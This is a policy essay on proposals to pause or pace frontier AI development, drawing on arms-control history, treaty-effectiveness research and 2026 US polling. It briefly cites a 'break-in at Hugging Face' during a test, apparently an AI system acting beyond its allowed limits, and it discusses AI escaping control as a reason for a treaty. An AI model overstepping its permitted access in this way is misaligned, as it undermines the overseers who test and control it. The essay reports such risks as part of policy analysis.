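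Almost anyone would rate human extinction as worse than the 0.76 threshold, so a government that accepted the 15 per cent risk estimate should already prefer a mutual pause. Disagreement is more likely to be about the size of the risk. If officials put it at 1 per cent but still expected racing to raise their chance of winning to 68 per cent, C would have to exceed about 25. An expert who convinces a minister that the risk is high may therefore do more than a campaign that describes how terrible extinction would be.

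How rivals expect the prize to be divided also matters. If the loser kept 30 per cent of it, the threshold for equal rivals would fall from 0.76 to 0.23. But The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying that "Whoever wins AI, wins", which expresses a belief that the winner takes the whole prize (W = 1). An insider who wants a pause has to argue against that belief as well as warn about the danger.

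The model supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Its "pause" still ends with one state safely building superintelligence, whereas a treaty like the MIRI draft would stop both states from building it. Each state in the model also makes only one choice and cannot cheat later. The model does show that wanting to win does not by itself make a pause irrational.

### What people inside the industry have asked for

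In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The employees asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast AI advances once it automates its own development.

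The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. They did not ask for a treaty either. The government could grant their whole request without ever slowing anything down. Still, the tools would matter if leaders came to believe that C was between 0.76 and 2.16, because each side would then pause only if it could check on the other. Fist, Khan and colleagues answered the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, with proposals that include early diplomacy and faster work on verification. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

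In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for slower progress, though he wrote that this "does not mean halting model training". He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

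According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of agreement for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. His model was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions.

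Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. But Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the United States could provide at most half of the one-year minimum Amodei hopes for without an agreement with China.

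Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which makes it less clear what China would gain from the bargain. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese state media and Trump both rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown.

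In November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The binding rules he outlined there were for American legislation, including speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He again urged the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He has not made a binding treaty a central demand, although a verified speed limit between the two countries would probably need one.

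### From a warning to international law

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the industry's warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama, so he knows from the inside how governments make treaties.

Customary international law already requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm abroad, and to take more care when the harm is easier to foresee. A company head's warning does not bind any state, but a government whose leading AI developers have publicly predicted disaster would find it hard to claim that it did not know of the risk.

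International courts have applied this duty mainly to environmental damage. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the argument is more likely to help diplomats than to win a judgment. States would still have to negotiate a treaty to limit training or require inspections of chips.

### Whether the companies would write rules to suit themselves

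The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the kind of regulation Amodei wants would help Anthropic and other large companies, because new competitors could not afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but bank examiners work for the supervisor, and banks cannot choose them.

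There is a good reply to the part of this objection that concerns motives. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Even if every company wanted to slow down, none would want to go first. A sincere company would therefore ask for common rules, but a self-serving one might too, so the request alone is not enough to judge a company's motives.

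A rule's terms determine which companies it burdens most. A cap on computing power for training would restrict the largest developers most, whereas an expensive certificate would burden newcomers more. Governments could also employ evaluators directly. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A treaty would raise the same concern between countries, since Chinese officials could fairly object to inspectors chosen by American companies.

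Commercial rivalry is another difficulty, raised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Scientific rivals sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did in 1975 when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for the new DNA technologies, but commercial rivals rarely do. The two arms agreements that best support the insider view covered weapons that governments bought and controlled, with no consumer market.

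### Nixon and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 advising the American arms control agency. When he visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons, an officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they cost much less than nuclear ones. Meselson drew the opposite conclusion, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and would only lose by showing other countries how to make a cheap substitute.

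In 1969 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, asked his Harvard colleague, the biologist Matthew Meselson, for his views on biological weapons. Meselson and the president's science advisers both recommended giving up the weapons, which acted slowly and depended on the weather. On 25 November Nixon renounced them and said the United States would destroy its stocks. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, because he believed American nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack.

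Public pressure helped to bring biological weapons to President Nixon's attention. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve agent. The accident involved a chemical weapon, but it drew attention to biological ones too. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of both, partly because critics in Congress were attacking the programme. Meselson had also worked in public, helping to organise a petition to the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, that about 5,000 scientists signed. Concern about accidents and chemical warfare prompted the review but did not determine its outcome, since Nixon kept chemical weapons even though they had caused more of the alarm.

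President Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons made an international ban easier to negotiate, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

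The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That year Meselson led a team to the city and traced the deaths to anthrax carried by the wind from the plant. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

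Insiders persuaded one superpower to give up an entire class of weapons when the officials involved saw little military advantage in keeping it (a W close to 0 in the model). Advocates of an AI treaty would have to win over governments that expect a great deal from the technology. The treaty would also need much better verification, because undetected cheating could be decisive.

### Pugwash and missile defence

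The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. At a meeting in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race. If one side wants 100 warheads to reach their targets and the other builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the first side can restore its position by building 200.

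Most of the Soviet scientists were unconvinced at first, because defensive weapons seemed obviously better than offensive ones. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, said much the same to Johnson in 1967. The scientists kept meeting, and some of the Soviet participants who had access to their leaders changed their minds. SALT began in November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two sites with no more than 100 interceptors per site. They later reduced the limit to one site each.

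Pugwash helped both sides reach a shared understanding of the problem, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the treaty. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary until 1968, was making the same argument through official channels. Soviet leaders also had reason to doubt their own defence around Moscow and to fear that the Americans would build a better one. The scientists gave both governments a respectable reason to accept a limit that they were coming to want for other reasons.

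American residents had some influence too. In 1968 and 1969 people near Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their suburbs. Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile fields, and in August 1969 the programme survived in the Senate only by the vice-president's casting vote. Many residents objected to the location, much as people now object to data centres. Even so, their protests made missile defence harder to support politically and gave Nixon another reason to accept limits on it. He maintained that he needed the programme as a bargaining chip, so stopping it altogether might have weakened his position in the talks.

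Each side could check compliance with the treaty using satellites and other national means of observation, because missile defence needs large radars and launch sites. American intelligence spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both arsenals continued to grow.

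The ABM Treaty also allowed either side to leave on six months' notice. By 2001 George W. Bush's advisers considered missile defence worth having, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. AI arms control also has opponents among insiders. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for a security institute, starts from AI's potential to increase a state's power. Officials who share this view could reverse a quiet agreement as easily as Bush left the ABM Treaty, which he did without a vote in Congress and with little public protest.

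## The case that public campaigns will not produce a good treaty

Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty easily, which campaigners can cite as a reason to keep the public involved. Sceptics answer that public involvement creates its own problems.

Some critics think campaigns fail because public opinion seldom changes foreign policy. Others expect campaigns to change policy, but in useless or harmful ways. The two claims need different evidence. If AI became a priority for British voters and Parliament then passed Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence, that would count against the first claim. Testing the second would require examining the law's exemptions, who enforced it and how developers responded.

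A campaign might lead to rules that the AI companies control, or to a treaty that nobody enforces. It might also get the treaty it wanted and leave the world worse off.

### Who steers the movement

A commenter below da Rui and Fournes's online essay on PauseAI raised the worry about control, passing on an argument from a private group chat. He warned that the chat's members seemed hostile to campaigns to stop AI. He favours such campaigns himself and did not think the argument was strong enough to justify abandoning them.

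The argument is that a campaign for a ban builds up a great deal of political will, but the campaigners are not especially skilled at politics, so more skilled people will take it over and use it for their own ends. The campaigners may sincerely want a treaty, but in practice they are working for whoever takes over.

His example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public by regulating the American railway companies. The companies may have ended up using it to suppress competition. The commenter was tentative about this history, and one example can show at most that an industry can capture its regulator.

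In the AI version, the leading companies set up a self-regulatory body and win it a seat on the panel that decides which AI research may go ahead. The panel forbids everyone else's research and lets the companies continue their own, perhaps under a treaty exemption for safety work. The public believes it has won a ban, while the companies keep developing superintelligence with fewer competitors. The commenter also suggested that people with close ties to Anthropic, or foreign interests that want to hurt American AI, might take over the movement.

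A treaty captured by AI companies seeking an exemption could entrench the companies that remain or leave China alone in the lead, so it would not necessarily be better than open competition, in which nobody can stop even if they want to. One alternative is private diplomacy, which is harder for outsiders to hijack. But AI companies would probably have better access to private talks than the public would, so they might find it easier to obtain the exemption there.

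PauseAI accepts that capture is a threat but thinks good design can prevent it. Its demand is specific, so supporters should notice if someone weakens it, and it relies on policy organisations to look for loopholes in proposed treaties. Its central team can withdraw the PauseAI name from a chapter that abandons the shared positions. It also tries to recruit across party lines, so that no party can draw away a large share of its members.

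A director of PauseAI Australia gave an example of this working. A volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investors that would account for a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative from another country who had campaigned on climate change warned that companies could exploit such guidelines, and gave examples of greenwashing.

These safeguards protect the movement better than they protect the treaty. An exemption can be added while lawyers are drafting the treaty, a stage PauseAI mostly leaves to others, or years later in a technical committee that few people follow. PauseAI's demand would also let whoever decides what counts as safe end the pause.

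Public concern about AI is growing anyway, which gives PauseAI a better argument. If PauseAI did not organise that concern, somebody else probably would, and they might care less about extinction.

Researchers could test the capture objection once governments adopt binding rules. They could compare the rules' text with what campaigners and companies had asked for, and check who sits on the body that grants exemptions. If the rules contained exemptions that companies had requested and campaigners had opposed, capture would be a likely explanation.

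### Treaties that change little

A treaty can also fall short of its aims without anyone capturing it. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the statistical research on whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the project found 224 studies among 24,096 records. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of these studies gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties. The world has more than 250,000 treaties.

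The studies measured very different things, such as trade, migration and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted the results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance could have thrown the estimate off. Suppose that a treaty's members cut child labour by 4 percentage points more than other countries, with a standard error of 2 points. Then

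Z = 4 ÷ 2 = 2,

and a value of about 2 or more is unlikely to arise by chance alone. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect stands out, which is different from how large it is. A cut of 20 points with a standard error of 10 would also give a Z of 2.

The researchers found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences if they break them.

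Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Poirier defines it as a specific sanction or other consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The researchers chose to compare treaties by field, enforcement and number of members before they saw the results, as their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows.

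Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. AI campaigners therefore risk winning a treaty that changes very little. They may be tempted to accept one without penalties, since governments will sign it more readily and supporters will see it as a victory. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose relies heavily on oversight through audits and tests. MIRI's draft has much harsher penalties, but the United States and China would have to agree to them.

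The study is weaker evidence about arms control. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it excluded the 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and would exclude a pact between the United States and China. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that researchers may not have studied some of these treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why arms control is hard to study. More than 190 countries have signed it and only North Korea has left, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. No country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But countries that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out, so many members might have gone without them anyway. CSIS's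 *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect, which reached different results. Because almost every country is a member, researchers have very few non-members for comparison.

The result on enforcement may not apply to arms control either. Security treaties often have no formal penalties, but Kaplow points out that states that break them routinely face pressure from other states, including sanctions and military attack. A study that measures only the penalties written into treaties would leave out this pressure. Countries may also agree to strict penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

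In the study, treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to have larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Large groups may have to weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This favours starting an AI treaty with the United States and China rather than with the whole UN.

The effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their press coverage and civil society involvement, may matter more than enforcement years later. If he is right, public campaigns could do some good even when the treaty is weak. But governments may tend to sign after they have begun to change their behaviour, which would produce the same pattern.

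### Whether a treaty is the right goal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to restricting AI even if the restrictions are sincere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled that out.

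They expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. A system that dangerously misread its instructions would therefore fail early, when it could do little damage. The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because it happened during a test, when a failure should be harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such policies will not hold, because the technical knowledge is already widespread, states can easily afford to train models, and training keeps getting cheaper. They also worry more about what people and companies will do with AI than about AI escaping control. Restrictions could make that problem worse by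 leaving the technology in fewer hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. Governments could pay people to find flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use, screen orders for synthetic biology, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Most of these measures would help however AI develops. Their proposal to encourage open models might not, and they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also favour more international cooperation, but object to treaties that restrict development.

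The journalist Derek Thompson responded to their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought its unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was possible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would need ever stricter controls, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask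 supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They cite the American government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software, under which it investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Scher and colleagues think specialised chips are a bottleneck in AI development, and that inspectors could track them much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. But their draft agreement also has to restrict research into better training methods, the kind of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan predict. Scher also acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

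Scher and colleagues concede several other drawbacks. Their agreement would:

- give up some of the benefits of more capable AI
- open some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer, they believe, than the present course
- end the American lead in AI
- risk exposing secrets to inspectors
- impose costs on industry and financial markets

They even write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They accept all this because they consider a race to superintelligence worse. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely.

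A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Let d be the amount by which a halt would reduce the probability of extinction, b the value of the benefits it would forgo, and L the value of what extinction would destroy. If nothing else mattered, the halt would be worthwhile when

d > b ÷ L.

If the forgone benefits came to 1 per cent of what extinction would destroy, a halt would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate the reduction, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

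Scher and colleagues' comparison with other industries still partly holds despite this objection. If strict rules make sense for risks hundreds of times smaller than 10 per cent, they would be justified even if the 10 per cent estimate were a hundred times too high, though a ban might not be.

Resilience has weaknesses too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build it, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting a few companies can be much simpler. Resilience is also a poor answer to extinction, since it relies on people recovering from the damage.

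One test of this dispute is how far the models anyone can download lag behind the best ones. If they still lagged by only a few months after governments tightened chip controls, Kapoor and Narayanan would be right that restrictions gain little time. If the lag grew to several years, a treaty based on chips would look more workable, though it might still do more harm than good.

Governments may not be able to wait to find out how dangerous AI will be. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to be ready to change course if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. But Scher and colleagues warn that a halt becomes harder to verify the longer it is delayed, as chips spread to more places and more companies learn to make them.

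## Whether public concern becomes a political priority

Most of the theories described so far rely at some point on worried citizens putting pressure on their governments. There is enough US polling on AI to test part of that assumption. About half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI, but hardly any call it the country's most important problem.

### How worried people are

The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited in June 2026. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. It then stayed between 50 and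 52 per cent through mid-2026, although AI systems became far more capable and ControlAI and PauseAI were campaigning.

Worry about losing jobs to technology did grow. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. The polling company Gallup found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27 per cent (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

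Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults conducted from 28 September to 4 October, after the summer's alarm. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many (48 per cent) were very concerned that people who want work cannot find it, and far more (74 per cent) were very concerned about petrol and energy prices.

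The overall level of concern does not show that the two parties have moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46 to 56 per cent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 per cent among Republicans. Among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. This makes a treaty harder to approve, because approval requires two-thirds of the Senate and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

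Polls about superintelligence itself have mostly come from groups that want to restrict it. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In a YouGov poll of British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

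A 2025 Gallup survey got a similar result on a milder question. Eighty per cent of adults preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has different aims and wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology.

The sponsors' choice of wording probably does not fully explain majorities this large. But respondents were agreeing to a restriction that a pollster proposed, and the American version included the condition "until it is proven safe", which few people would oppose. Respondents were also not asked what they would give up for the restriction.

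### How much AI matters to them

To find out whether AI is a priority, pollsters have to compare it with other issues. Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote, and published the results in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority, and Boston 25 News reported the answers in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

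Other surveys let people answer in their own words. Pew Research Center asked voters what they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). Gallup asks a new sample of adults each month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (*Most Important Problem*). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters.

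| Survey in 2026 | What the figures count | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October | Voters who call the issue very important to their vote | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Voters who want it to be a high priority for Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | Lower living costs, about 80% |
| Punchbowl News, April | Staff who put it in voters' top three | 6% (with data centres) | Inflation, 93% |
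| Pew Research Center, July | Voters who name it as the topic for candidates | Not among the main answers, the smallest of which got 4% | The economy, 29% |
| Gallup, September | Adults who name it as the most important problem | 1% (all technology) | Government and poor leadership, 30% |

AI polls best when people can choose as many issues as they like. The percentages of voters who called each of Pew's 16 issues very important add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight. AI ranked eleventh, with a percentage a little below the average for the list.

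Gallup has no separate category for AI and counts it under "Advancement of computers/technology". That category never rose above 1 per cent between November 2025 and September 2026 (monthly figures; Gallup, 2026). It was below half a per cent from May to July and 1 per cent in August and September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In a sample of 1,200 adults, the number Gallup interviewed in July, that is a rise from fewer than six people to about twelve, which could easily be chance. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1 per cent gave that answer in September. Gallup's September interviews began on the 1st, so they may have missed much of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

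This question can make an issue look weaker than it is. In the same month only 1 per cent named abortion and fewer than half a per cent named guns, yet candidates for Congress choose their positions on both carefully. Each issue has an organised constituency that will vote on it alone, and politicians know who those voters are. That supports PauseAI's claim that organisation can matter more than the number of people who are worried. But AI would first need such a constituency, and in April congressional staff saw little sign of one.

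### AI in the midterm elections

Donors on both sides of the argument about AI regulation put money into the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a super PAC, supports candidates who prefer light national rules to stricter state laws. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both figures cover only early contributions.

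Neither group was campaigning for or against a treaty. The spending is still relevant to Miotti and colleagues' expectation that a ban on superintelligence would meet little organised opposition, because parts of the industry were willing to spend more than $100 million to resist much weaker rules.

Data centres gave candidates a clearer reason to talk about AI. In Pew Research Center's October figures, 61 per cent of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8 per cent liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, more disliked such leaders (44 per cent) than liked them (14 per cent).

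The exit poll mentioned earlier, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, seems hard to reconcile with Pew's 44 per cent for AI a month before, and even harder with Gallup's 1 per cent. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres and did not ask people to rank them against the economy. Interest may also have grown during the campaign. Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian overview of the campaign, notes that a September Emerson poll placed AI regulation among the main influences on voters' choices, along with the war with Iran, jobs and petrol prices. Voters evidently cared more about AI than Gallup's figure alone suggests, but none of these polls shows that many of them voted because of extinction risk.

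Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by July. When Pew Research Center asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on 12 areas of policy, 51 per cent agreed with neither on AI. The next highest figure was 33 per cent, on the budget deficit. Supporters of a treaty will need Republican senators, so they are better off if voters associate AI with neither party than if they associate it with the Democrats. This may not last, since by October 54 per cent of those who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of those who supported Republicans.

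### What usually follows an alarm

The American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

- Experts are worried about a problem, but most people ignore it.
- A dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
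- People learn what a solution would cost, including what they themselves would have to give up.
- Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some push the frightening thought away, and some are bored. By then another problem is usually attracting attention.
- The issue receives only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies that politicians created during the alarm often keep working.

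Downs thought that an issue was likely to follow this course if most people did not suffer from it much, if its causes also brought large benefits to many people or to a powerful few, and if it did not stay exciting. AI fits the first two conditions well. Few people have been harmed by a system that escaped control, and hundreds of millions use chatbots. The third is less certain, because new incidents may keep the subject in the news. If Downs was right, unless something renews the alarm of 2026, it will fade as people learn what they would lose if AI development halted.

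An issue can quickly become less important to voters, as gun policy did in 2022. In May of that year, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Gallup (2022) found that shortly afterwards 55 per cent of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote. Four months later, the figure had dropped by 17 points. Congress had passed a law on gun violence in the meantime, which may have persuaded some people that the problem was being dealt with.

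Public concern about terrorism faded more slowly. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern, compared with less than 1 per cent in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists.

Congress passed its gun law in about a month, but arms treaties usually take years, and a campaign cannot expect the public to stay alarmed throughout the talks. It would have to use the alarm to obtain something that continues after the alarm fades, such as a government's formal instruction to its diplomats to negotiate, or an agency whose staff work on verification. Campaigners cannot use Downs's cycle to predict how long they have, since attention to guns fell within months while attention to terrorism took years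 to disappear.

### Whether legislators respond to the people who contact them

Campaigners may not need the whole electorate if a few constituents can change a legislator's vote. Comparing legislators who receive many letters with those who receive few would be misleading, because people may write most to legislators who already agree with them. Two field experiments avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators would hear from constituents.

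For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with groups that wanted New Hampshire to ban workplace smoking. The groups asked their supporters to email some legislators but not others. Bergan compared how the two sets of legislators voted and concluded that the emails had substantially increased support for the bill. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment with phone calls to Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the true effect could be quite a bit smaller or larger.

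These experiments are good evidence that contact from constituents can change votes, and they come close to the test that would separate ControlAI's view of legislators from PauseAI's. They do not show that contact would work as well for an AI treaty. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,500 people and a member of the US House about 760,000. As a share of constituents, one email in New Hampshire is therefore equivalent to

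760,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 217

emails to a member of Congress. By that measure, the 92 messages per district that ControlAI hopes to send with each appeal are worth less than half an email. A congressional office that rarely hears about AI might still notice 92 messages, so the comparison is probably too harsh.

The bills were also easier to support than a treaty would be. Few legislators have strong views on bullying that conflict with their constituents', and a state smoking ban does not depend on what a rival country does. A legislator voting on a treaty would hear from party leaders, AI companies and the armed forces, so a few dozen calls would have less influence. Legislators would also vote only after a president had negotiated the treaty.

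Legislators sometimes do not know what voters want. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the state House the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Here too, most legislators had probably heard little from voters on the issue. The study provides some evidence for the CeSIA commenter's argument that surveys could show legislators how much support exists, provided that the surveys cover each legislator's own district.

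### Who influences foreign policy

Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page studied the later step, from opinion to foreign policy, in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005). They used surveys from 1974 to 2002 in which the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations put many of the same questions to the public and to leaders, including government officials, business executives, union leaders and foreign policy experts.

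Jacobs and Page used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how closely officials' views followed those of each other group when the remaining groups' views were held constant. For example, 70 per cent of the public and 40 per cent of executives might support a measure. If officials' support is close to the executives' level on many such questions, the executives' estimated influence will be greater than the public's. The researchers also checked whether a group's views in one survey predicted officials' views in a later one.

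Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence on officials. Experts came second, though Jacobs and Page suspected that business had influenced the experts too. Labour had a smaller effect, and the general public had little or none.

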